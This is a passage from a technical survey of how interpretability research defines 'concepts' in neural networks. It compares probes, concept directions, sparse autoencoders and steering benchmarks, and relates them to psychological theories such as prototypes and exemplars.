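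Another reply, which Sutter and colleagues discuss, is to restrict the functions, for example to linear ones. In the largest language model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task more closely during training. They find this intuitively convincing but have no formal argument for it, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. The restriction also brings back a geometric assumption, because the test now finds only concepts that lie in linear subspaces.

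The four animals from the previous section would be a problem for such a test. The tiger is at (1, 1), the zebra at (−1, −1), the lion at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1), and an animal counts as striped if the product of its coordinates is positive. If we rotate the plane by any angle and replace one of the lion's new coordinates with the tiger's or the zebra's, either swap should make the lion striped. But after rotating back, the products of the lion's coordinates for the two swaps have opposite signs or are both zero, so at least one swap fails. Replacing both coordinates works, but it turns the lion into a tiger or a zebra and would work for any other labels too. A more flexible function than a rotation could isolate the stripes, but could also isolate a meaningless property that the tiger and the lion share.

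Editing the photograph avoids this problem, because it doesn't require a map into the activations. But it can't show whether the network has a variable for stripes. A network might add up hundreds of small pieces of evidence for "zebra", each from a black-and-white edge in a different part of the picture. Painting stripes into the photograph would change its score just as it would change the score of a network with a single variable for stripes.

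## A concept as a unit the network itself uses

Under the last of the five positions, researchers first find the units that the network computes with, and only then ask whether people have names for them. Tests that start with a human concept such as "striped" may show that stripes matter to a network, but they won't reveal the black-and-white edges that the network may be adding up.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" and do not require a human description of it. Reusable means that the same unit occurs in different contexts. The word "bank" is not a concept in this sense, because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The meaning "financial institution" is a concept, even if a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell that it is present.

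This definition doesn't require the network to use the concept. Barez and colleagues apply that requirement to the structure in activation space that represents the concept, which must both predict the concept and influence the related behaviour. In one passage they also say that the structure corresponds to something people can interpret. That would mean no structure could represent a concept that has no human description, although their formal definition of the structure doesn't repeat this condition.

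### What a list leaves out

The best argument for this position is that an explanation should name what the network computes with, and a list written in advance can't include concepts nobody expected. A researcher who tests "striped", "hooved" and "furry" can rank these three concepts but can't discover a fourth. When Ghorbani and colleagues extracted concepts automatically, the most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. TCAV could have tested a concept as ordinary as "jersey", but only if someone had thought of it.

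In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a network that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. Their method traced the error mainly to two concepts, which they interpreted as dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, but few researchers would have listed them as a concept for "shovel". Some useful units may have no name, for instance in networks trained to play chess.

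### Clusters and factors

Ghorbani and colleagues cut 50 photographs of a class into segments at three levels of detail, resized the segments and ran each one through the network. They then clustered the segments by their activation vectors at one layer, removed outliers far from the centre of their cluster, and treated each cluster as a concept. With this method, a concept has to recur within a class. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so it forms a cluster, while grass that appears in only one does not.

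In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered about 210,000 words from news sentences by their activation vectors. They chose 1,000 clusters, mainly to avoid very large and very small ones. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and judged 243 of them meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages and a closely related one contained decimals used for sums of money, though standard part-of-speech labels put both in one category. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "granny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's gender.

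Dalvi and colleagues treat a cluster as a candidate concept until a person finds a linguistic relation between its words. They call the 36 clusters where no relation was found uninterpretable, but allow that BERT may have learned relations that people can't grasp. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering procedure but counts every cluster as a concept. Under that definition, those 36 clusters would be concepts too, though nothing inside BERT would be different.

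Clustering also forces each item into a single group, which is a problem for a picture that shows both stripes and grass. CRAFT avoids this with non-negative matrix factorisation. Fel and colleagues take photographs that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cut crops from them. They put the crops' activation vectors in the rows of a matrix *A* and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

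minimise ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with *U* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

Each column of *W* is a direction that represents a concept, and each row of *U* lists how much of every concept one crop contains. Here is an example with two neurons and the directions (1, 0) for striped hide and (0.6, 0.8) for grass:

| Crop | Activation vector | Amount of hide | Amount of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| hide | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| grass | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2 |
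| hide and grass | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |

If the first two crops were the centres of two clusters, the third would join the hide cluster and its grass would disappear from the explanation. Factorisation keeps both the hide and the grass. But the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduce all three vectors exactly without negative amounts, and then the concepts are the two neurons. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that factorisations of this kind are generally not unique.

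CRAFT can also split a concept that looks like a mixture. It takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate. When asked to find the odd one out among five crops, non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

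Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that clustering and factorisation are both forms of dictionary learning. All such methods rebuild the activations from a limited set of vectors, called the dictionary, under different constraints. Clustering allows only one dictionary entry per item, and CRAFT forbids negative amounts. Principal component analysis requires the entries to be at right angles and picks the directions in which the activations vary most. It can miss the dog's head in photographs of dogs, because a head that appears in every photograph adds little variation. In tests on three image classifiers, principal component analysis rebuilt the activations most accurately but gave the least consistent concepts when the researchers changed the sample of images.

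*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the same framework to concept bottleneck models, whose dictionaries come from human labels, so the mathematics alone doesn't make a concept a unit the network itself uses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary, usually with several times as many directions as the layer has neurons. For an activation vector *a*, it computes a strength *z*ᵢ for each direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results:

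*z* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*)

*â* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and many versions add a constant vector to *â*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. Each direction must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every direction and halving every strength.

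With the two directions from the table, a suitable encoder is *z*₁ = ReLU(*a*₁ − 0.75*a*₂) and *z*₂ = ReLU(1.25*a*₂). For the crop with hide and grass, this gives *z*₁ = 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and *z*₂ = 1. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), so the error is zero. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. Using the two neurons as the dictionary also gives zero error, but the strengths are 2.6 and 0.8, so the penalty is 0.34. Over all three crops, the penalty is 0.8 for the directions and 0.92 for the neurons. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the directions, although both dictionaries are equally good by factorisation alone.

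The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. For the crop with only hide, (3 − *z*)² + 0.1*z* is smallest at *z* = 2.95, not 3. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths.

In this method, a concept is a dictionary feature, which consists of a direction and a rule for when the feature is active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule limits what a sparse autoencoder can find. With ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. In the earlier example, no single feature can be active for the tiger and the zebra but not for the lion and the cow, so "striped" would have to be split into at least two features.

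### What separates a concept from a statistic

Any set of activations has countless statistics, such as the average output of the first hundred neurons, and most of them are not concepts. Fitting the activations well isn't enough to identify which ones are. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* gives an example in which a layer shows one of two patterns, each half of the time. In one explanation, two equally common concepts each always produce their own pattern. In the other, concept A is present in 75% of inputs and produces the first pattern two-thirds of the time and the second pattern otherwise, while concept B is present in the remaining 25% and always produces the second. Both explanations predict the same activations, but when the second pattern appears, only one concept could be present under the first explanation, whereas A and B are equally likely under the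 other. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can also disagree in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a case in which they shared only 30% of their dictionary features.

So a definition needs a further criterion. Barez and colleagues require a concept to be reused across contexts. This rules out a direction that responds to only one photograph, but not the average of a hundred neurons, which one can compute for every input. They also require a concept to be distinct, but they don't say how to measure distinctness.

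Compression is easier to measure. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats sparsity as a special case of a broader goal, describing activations in as few bits as possible. A sparse dictionary doesn't always meet that goal. The sparsest dictionary for a million photographs has a separate entry for each photograph, so only one entry is active at a time. But it takes about 20 bits to specify which one, and the dictionary is just a list of the photographs. Counting only the active entries misses this waste, which counting bits reveals.

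However, a compact description may combine properties that a person would separate. Suppose that red and triangular always occur together, each with a strength of 1 along perpendicular directions. The sparsity penalty is 2 if each property has its own dictionary feature, but only 1.41 if a single feature lies halfway between them. A sparse autoencoder would probably find "red triangle", but the activations alone don't show whether the network ever treats the two properties differently.

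Showing that the network uses a concept takes a test of causal use, which also involves the later layers. CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and measures how much the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that involves it, alone or in combination with others. If the score is 4*m*₁ + 2*m*₂, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the random numbers for the concepts "hide" and "grass", the indices are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2.

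But causal use alone is too broad a criterion. In the earlier layer with two neurons, where the gradient of the zebra score was (0.6, −0.8), a small step changes the score in every direction except those at right angles to the gradient, so nearly every direction would count as a concept. Combining causal use with compression is more selective, because the direction must also be part of a compact description.

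The remaining criterion, that people recognise the concept, is poor evidence that the network has learned something. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes research in which language models with random weights yielded dictionary features about as interpretable as those of trained models. Most of the interpretable ones responded to something simple, such as a single word fragment. Since a random network has learned nothing, its features reflect patterns in the input text. Requiring recognisability also excludes any unit that people don't understand, which is the limit this position was meant to remove.

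### Two working definitions

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) design the network so that it causally uses the concepts. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers, so the class scores depend only on the dictionary features. The classifier uses special layers that, for any given input, together amount to multiplying that input by a matrix, so each score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one photograph, a concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". But the matrix depends on the input, so removing yellow wouldn't necessarily lower the score by 4.3%.

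All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain the network's mistakes. When the network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, four concepts supported both classes, including one for balls and one for jerseys. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contributions, accuracy fell faster than when they removed them in order of their Sobol indices. At one layer, a few concepts contributed to every decision, and accuracy dropped sharply when they were removed. These concepts pass the test of causal use but do little to explain why the network classifies a photograph as a school bus rather than a zebra.

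Naming the concepts is the last step in FaCT, and it is optional. An automatic method called CLIP-Dissect suggested "flexible" for a concept the researchers describe as limbs and "rugby" for one they describe as a person with a shirt, even though they picked the best of three suggestions each time. The bad names don't affect the concepts' contributions. When 38 volunteers rated interpretability, the concepts scored well above the network's original channels, but a concept with a low rating still counts as a concept.

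FaCT's weakness is that the network uses these concepts because the researchers built it that way. The modified network's accuracy is less than 3% below that of the original classifier, but the explanation applies to the modified network, and the original may compute with something other than these concepts.

*Interpreto* works with unmodified networks, and its definition requires concepts to be both interpretable and used by the model. Under the paper's additional test of understanding, a person should be able to predict a concept's strength from the input, and the output from the strengths of the concepts. The software splits the network at a layer, learns concepts from the activations, labels them and estimates their importance. It can learn concepts through clustering, factorisation or a sparse autoencoder, or treat each neuron as a concept. None of these methods guarantees that the results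 meet the definition, so the software may list units that don't.

Suppose a dictionary feature provides 40% of the score for "zebra". It responds to some photographs of grass, some of snow and some of printed text, and nobody can predict which. This feature is a concept in FaCT but not under *Interpreto*'s definition. Someone who needs an explanation they can follow has good reason to leave it out, but it may be the most important feature for someone checking the network for unexpected faults.

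## How the definition decides the method and the answer

To test whether a classifier uses the concept "striped" to recognise zebras, a researcher first has to choose a definition of "concept", because each definition requires different materials and supports a different conclusion.

| If a concept is | the researcher must supply | methods that apply | a yes allows one to say | what would refute it |
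|---|---|---|---|---|
| a set of labelled examples | pictures that people labelled striped or not striped | probes, concept bottleneck models | this layer holds information that separates what these people called striped | the probe does no better on new pictures than one trained on shuffled labels |
| a direction | labelled pictures, a layer and a rule for computing the direction | TCAV, difference of averages | a small step this way raises the zebra score of most zebra photographs | directions from random pictures do the same |
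| a larger shape | labelled pictures, a layer and a family of shapes | region classifiers, subspace methods | zebra photographs lie where striped things lie | zebras lie elsewhere, or invented labels fit equally well |
| a causal variable | an edit that changes only the stripes, or an algorithm with a variable for them | edited photographs, interchange interventions | changing the stripes changes the answer | a clean edit leaves the zebra score alone |
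| a unit of the network's own | unlabelled pictures, a dictionary size and, afterwards, a name | clustering, factorisation, sparse autoencoders | some unit responds to stripes and feeds the zebra score | no unit matches, or switching off the match changes nothing |

Failing to find a concept rules out less than it seems to. A failed probe shows only that one kind of probe did not detect the concept at one layer, and a dictionary without a unit for stripes may be too small.

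Suppose the classifier recognises zebras by black-and-white edges, and most of the researcher's striped pictures are black and white. A probe and a step along its direction will probably both give a positive result for stripes, as with the earlier network that relied on colour. A region classifier probably will too, as will painting a zebra plain brown, which lowers its score. But turning the stripes into a chequered pattern keeps the edges, so the score hardly changes. A sparse autoencoder might find a unit for the edges that also responds to chessboards and printed pages, but no unit for stripes.

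Researchers have compared some of these methods on the same networks, mostly language models.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on detecting a concept in a text and on steering a language model to mention the concept in its answers. It used two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, at two layers each, and 500 concepts. The concepts came from labels that an automatic system had given to the dictionary features of public sparse autoencoders for these models.

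For each concept, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering a range of instructions while working the concept into its answers. The negative examples were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. Each method could train on 144 examples per concept. The test used about 72 more and included harder negatives, which contained a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive text gets a higher value than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

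For steering, each method got ten instructions per concept, five for choosing how strongly to steer and five for the test. A language model gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

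| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| dictionary feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
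| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

In the detection column, "prompting" means that a separate language model reads the text and rates it. In the steering column, it means that Gemma gets a written instruction to include the concept.

Dictionary features did badly on both tasks, but using the labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the detection gap therefore seems to come from the automatic labels, not the dictionary, and Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels. However, counting words reached 0.914 without using Gemma's activations, so a method can detect concepts well in these texts without showing much about the network.

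The better-chosen features didn't steer the model any better. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers the explanation that the features that respond to a concept often aren't the ones that make the model produce it. For example, one feature responded strongly to word fragments such as "_primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if completing "primary school".

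### Probes built from dictionary features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied only detection but used 113 datasets, mostly of existing text. The tasks included telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through the larger Gemma 2 model and took the activation vector for the last word fragment at layer 20. They then picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on the strengths of those features alone.

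Kantamneni and colleagues compared the dictionary probes with a linear probe on the original activations and four other standard classifiers. To avoid choosing a method based on the test results, they selected the one that did best on validation data for each dataset and counted only that method's test result. They did this with and without the dictionary probes among the options. The dictionary probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them made the average test result slightly worse.

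That result came from plenty of clean data, where a dictionary would not be expected to help much. It should help more when examples are scarce, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise. The researchers therefore cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. The dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, they often did worse than the ordinary linear probe.

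An earlier report had found a small advantage for dictionary features. It pooled each feature over the whole text instead of using only the last position. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which the dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. After they gave the ordinary probes a good pooling method too, the share fell to 8.7%.

### What later comparisons changed

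Methods trained on labelled examples still lead at detecting concepts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a newer probe that beats the ordinary linear one by an average of 3.1 percentage points on a subset of the same datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the researchers know exactly which concepts are present and the labels are not in doubt. Linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

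The results for steering have changed more. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched dictionary features to the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, the chosen features steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Selecting features partly by their effect on the output helped only modestly, which fits poorly with the explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

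But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They showed that a dictionary contains some features that steer well. Wu and colleagues started from a given concept and tested how well its feature steers, so the two results are compatible. For example, a dictionary whose best features are about chemistry is of little use to someone who needs to steer towards baseball.

All of these tests treat a concept as either present or absent. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) steered four language models towards categories such as animals and countries, and also rewarded variety, so a method that produced only dogs scored poorly. In the smallest model, planes and higher-dimensional equivalents that didn't have to pass through the origin scored 1.54–1.59 out of 2. A single direction, calculated as the difference of averages, scored 1.04, and dictionary features scored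 0.99. Sampling points at random around the category's average activation scored 1.39, so much of the advantage came from starting at that average. The dictionary features didn't start there, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. On the larger models, prompting generally did best.

Prompting is a hard baseline for steering to beat, since these models were trained to follow instructions. But the other methods are meant to find what in a model's activations represents a concept, and getting a model to talk about baseball by telling it to doesn't show that.

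### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the poor results come from one type of task, detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept at the start. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher is trying to discover an unknown concept. A concept can be unknown in this sense even if it is familiar. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

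Peng and colleagues give the example of a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on headlines, picks the features that predict clicks and has a language model name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis that someone can test on the headlines without the autoencoder. They report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models. They also explain that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection, because it leads to a bad hypothesis that the later test can reject rather than to a wrong answer.

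The detection results fit the proposal well. Dictionary features did worse even though the 500 concepts came from the dictionaries' own labels, which should have favoured those features. The steering results fit less well. The linear probe used labelled examples but scored 0.098, below the dictionary features' 0.165, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 with the same examples. Labels were evidently not enough for good steering, since the probe learned only to separate texts, while ReFT-r1 also learned to change the model's output.

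Kantamneni and colleagues ran two small tests that come close to discovery. In a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's, they noticed a feature that separated the two fairly well but responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar repeatedly failed to match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences really were ungrammatical. Both finds are useful, but an ordinary linear probe also led to them. A dictionary can suggest many separate properties where a probe gives only one, but the tests didn't measure this advantage.

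*SAE-Audit* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a dictionary might miss. It used 1,000 clinical trial descriptions in which people had marked 167 attributes of the eligibility criteria. For each attribute, the researchers chose the best dictionary feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. Only 58 attributes had a feature with an F1 above 0.5. By that standard, someone relying on single features would miss about two-thirds of the attributes.

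The same study also has evidence for the proposal. Dictionary features predicted whether a trial would be completed only 1.8 percentage points more accurately than random directions, a difference that could be due to chance. But the names given to dictionary features passed verification significantly more often than those given to random directions, so the dictionary was more useful for suggesting what to look for than for making the prediction.

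The first half of the proposal holds up for detection, and the second half is plausible but less well tested. A dictionary can reveal a concept nobody thought of, but a concept's absence from it is only weak evidence that the network lacks that concept.

### Disagreement and failure

In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe a case where two methods give different answers and both are right. They printed the word "husky" faintly over photographs of cats, which made a classifier less accurate. They then computed a direction for the watermark in several ways and used each direction both to detect the watermark and to remove its effect. To remove the effect, they subtracted the part of the activation vector that lay along the direction.

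A linear classifier's direction detected the watermark with an F1 of 0.89, but removing that direction left 39% of the lost accuracy unrecovered. A direction computed from the differences between marked and unmarked copies detected the watermark with an F1 of 0.51, about chance, but removing it left only 4% of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

The earlier layer in which neuron 1 responded to stripes and brightness, and neuron 2 only to brightness, shows how this can happen. With the watermark in place of the stripes, the activations might be:

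| Photograph | Activations | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | Neuron 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dim, unmarked | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| bright, unmarked | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| dim, marked | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| bright, marked | (7, 5) | 2 | 7 |

As before, subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels the brightness, so the difference detects the watermark better than neuron 1 alone. But neuron 1 alone is better for removing the watermark. Taking out the part of (3, 1) that lies along the detecting direction gives (2, 2), so the photograph still differs from its unmarked copy at (1, 1) and now just looks brighter. Setting neuron 1 to zero turns both copies into (0, 1), so the later layers can no longer distinguish them.

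One direction can detect the watermark while a different one removes its effect. The linear probe in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues is probably a similar case, since it was excellent at detection and nearly useless for steering. But the best methods for detection and steering aren't always different. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested ten concepts from the same benchmark and found that the methods ranked in the same order for both tasks. A good detector isn't always poor at removal, either. When Zaigrajew and colleagues removed attributes such as smiling from representations of faces, using the linear classifier's direction barely affected photographs without the attribute, while using the difference of averages reduced accuracy on them by 15.3 percentage points.

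A method has failed if it answers its own question poorly and another method answers the same question better. In the paper on probes for Gemini, a linear probe trained with the researchers' own settings had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the ordinary linear probe from the earlier study had 0.944. Both probes were linear and had to separate the same labelled texts, so a different definition can't explain the lower figure. The researchers attribute it to training settings meant for much larger probes. Sparse autoencoders fail in the same way on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, where the correct answer is known and linear probes come closer to it.

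Sometimes the problem is a feature's name. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary feature described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 for English sentences and 0.64 for French ones, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature detects the English words "living room" almost perfectly and fails only when judged as a detector of living rooms in general.

The labels can be wrong too. The feature for bad grammar had an AUROC of only 0.76 against the original labels. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences again, their majority disagreed with a quarter of those labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature matched the new judgements more often than the ordinary probe did.

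A probe can find stripes in the zebra classifier even if editing the stripes out of a photograph doesn't lower the zebra score, because the classifier can hold the information without using it. But if two researchers edit the stripes out of the same photographs and only one sees the zebra score fall, at least one of the edits has changed something else, such as the number of black-and-white edges.

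## Theories of human concepts applied to networks

Several of the methods described so far depend on older theories of concepts from psychology and philosophy. These theories are about what allows a person to recognise a dog, expect it to bark and think about dogs when none is around. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most cognitive scientists now take a concept to be a mental representation rather than an ability. A representation here is a physical item that carries meaning, like a word on a page. If this view is right, it makes sense to look for something similar among a network's activations.

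### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes such a definition as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and together sufficient. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. Margolis and Laurence point out that the theory would explain both how people categorize things and how they learn concepts. A person would decide whether something is a bird by checking that each component of the concept applies, and would learn the concept by putting it together from components they already have.

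But few everyday concepts seem to have such definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) was "game", since board games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall have no obvious feature in common. People also don't treat all members of a category alike. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) reports that people can reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of a category, and that these ratings predict their performance on other tasks. A penguin meets any definition of "bird" as fully as a robin does, so the classical theory doesn't explain why people would treat the two differently.

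In prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work, a category is organised around its most typical members, and other things belong to it to the extent that they resemble those members. Many later models treat the prototype as an average of the members. But Rosch warned in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that her principles concern how categories form in a culture and are not a model of how adults sort things in their minds.

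Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store individual examples, called exemplars, and compare new items with them. Nosofsky (1986), in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, made this theory geometric by representing exemplars as points in a space. Similarity falls with distance, commonly as exp(−distance).

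Prototype and exemplar models often agree, but it is easy to find a case where they don't. Suppose that things differ in only one measurement. Category A has exemplars at 0, 0 and 6, category B has three at 4, and a new item is at 6. A's average is 2 and B's is 4, so the new item is closer to B's average and a prototype model puts it in B. An exemplar model adds up its similarity to each stored example:

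A: exp(−6) + exp(−6) + exp(0) ≈ 1.005

B: exp(−2) + exp(−2) + exp(−2) ≈ 0.406

The probability of choosing A is A's share of the total, 1.005 / 1.411 ≈ 0.71. One perfect match outweighs three moderately close ones.

This result depends on how steeply similarity falls with distance. Exemplar models usually compute similarity as exp(−*c* × distance), where *c* is a sensitivity parameter. With *c* = 0.3, the probability of A drops to 0.45 and both models predict B. The exemplar model's prediction switches at a *c* of about 0.5, so people who chose B might still be comparing exemplars.

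The models also divide the line differently. The prototype model assigns everything below 3 to A and everything above 3 to B. With *c* = 1, the exemplar model assigns everything below about 1.8 or above about 5.5 to A, and everything in between to B.

### Theories, spaces and atoms

Both kinds of model take for granted which things are similar. Murphy and Medin (1985), in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, argued that similarity is too flexible to take for granted. Plums and lawnmowers have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms and less than 10,001. People's beliefs about how the world works determine which properties count. If a guest at a party jumps into the pool fully dressed, the others may conclude that the guest is drunk. Jumping into pools isn't part of anyone's concept of drunkenness, but drunkenness would explain the jump. On this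 view, explanations hold a concept together and link it to other concepts. This idea also comes up in the dispute over whether neurons are concepts.

Peter Gärdenfors kept similarity but restricted the shapes that concepts can have. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he described spaces whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colours. A natural concept is a convex region of such a space, so anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) defines this formally and gives two of Gärdenfors's reasons for it, that people divide up colours this way and that convex regions are relatively easy to learn. Sorting by the nearest prototype always produces convex regions, but sorting by exemplars may not, as the two pieces of category A show.

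In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended atomism, the view that most concepts expressed by single words, such as "dog", are like symbols with no internal structure. On this view, "dog" means dog because dogs reliably cause the symbol to occur, whatever the person believes about them. One of his arguments that concepts aren't prototypes is that prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. People understand "pet fish" from its parts, yet they couldn't work out its prototype from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

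Edouard Machery went further in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He argued that people have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory for the same category, that these have little in common, and that people use them for different tasks. He concluded that "concept" doesn't refer to a single kind of thing and that psychologists should stop using the word. If something similar holds for networks, some of the five positions in this field may describe different things that can coexist. A network could have both a direction for the average dog and a memory of particular dogs in its training data.

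### Matching theories to methods

Few of the methods for explaining networks were built to test a theory of human concepts, but most resemble one.

| Theory | Methods that presuppose something like it | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| definitions | attribute lists, concept bottleneck models | a bottleneck model can weigh attributes against each other, so a missing one need not be decisive |
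| prototypes | difference of averages, clusters with a centre | the average depends on which examples the researcher collected |
| exemplars | region classifiers based on closeness to examples | the examples are the researcher's and not those the network learned from |
| explanatory theories | causal models of how concepts affect one another | the researcher often supplies the causal model, and the network may contain nothing like it |
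| conceptual spaces | convexity tests, directions for qualities such as sweetness | a layer's neurons need not correspond to qualities that people perceive |
| atomism | one neuron or dictionary feature for each concept | Fodor's symbols also combine into thoughts |

Koh and colleagues used bird labels that assign the same attributes to every member of a species. Within their dataset, each species' combination of attributes works as a definition, so the labels come close to the classical theory. But the combination doesn't define "crow" outside the dataset, because a crow with white wings is still a crow.

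For prototypes, the match with one method is exact. Let *p* be the average activation vector of the striped photographs and *n* the average of the others. A new vector *a* is closer to *p* if ‖*a* − *p*‖² < ‖*a* − *n*‖². Multiplying this out and cancelling ‖*a*‖² leaves

*a* · (*p* − *n*) > (‖*p*‖² − ‖*n*‖²) / 2

This is a linear classifier whose direction is the difference of averages. With this threshold, it sorts photographs by the nearest prototype. *n* is odd as psychology, since people presumably have no idea of a typical non-striped thing. Other linear probes need not use the averages. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for instance, adopt a prototype definition of concepts such as envy, but a probe trained to separate texts need not follow that definition.

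Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept density is nearly an exemplar model, except that its measure of closeness depends on the squared distance. Their support vector classifier is less like one, because it discards many examples.

### Robins, penguins and language models

If language models have prototypes like people's, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using typicality ratings from three 1970s studies, two of them by Rosch. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated an orange, for example, as a more typical fruit than a squash. The researchers compared these ratings with more than 40 models, from old word vectors to language models with 72 billion parameters.

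They first sorted each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured agreement between the clusters and the categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Every model did better than chance, with an average of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

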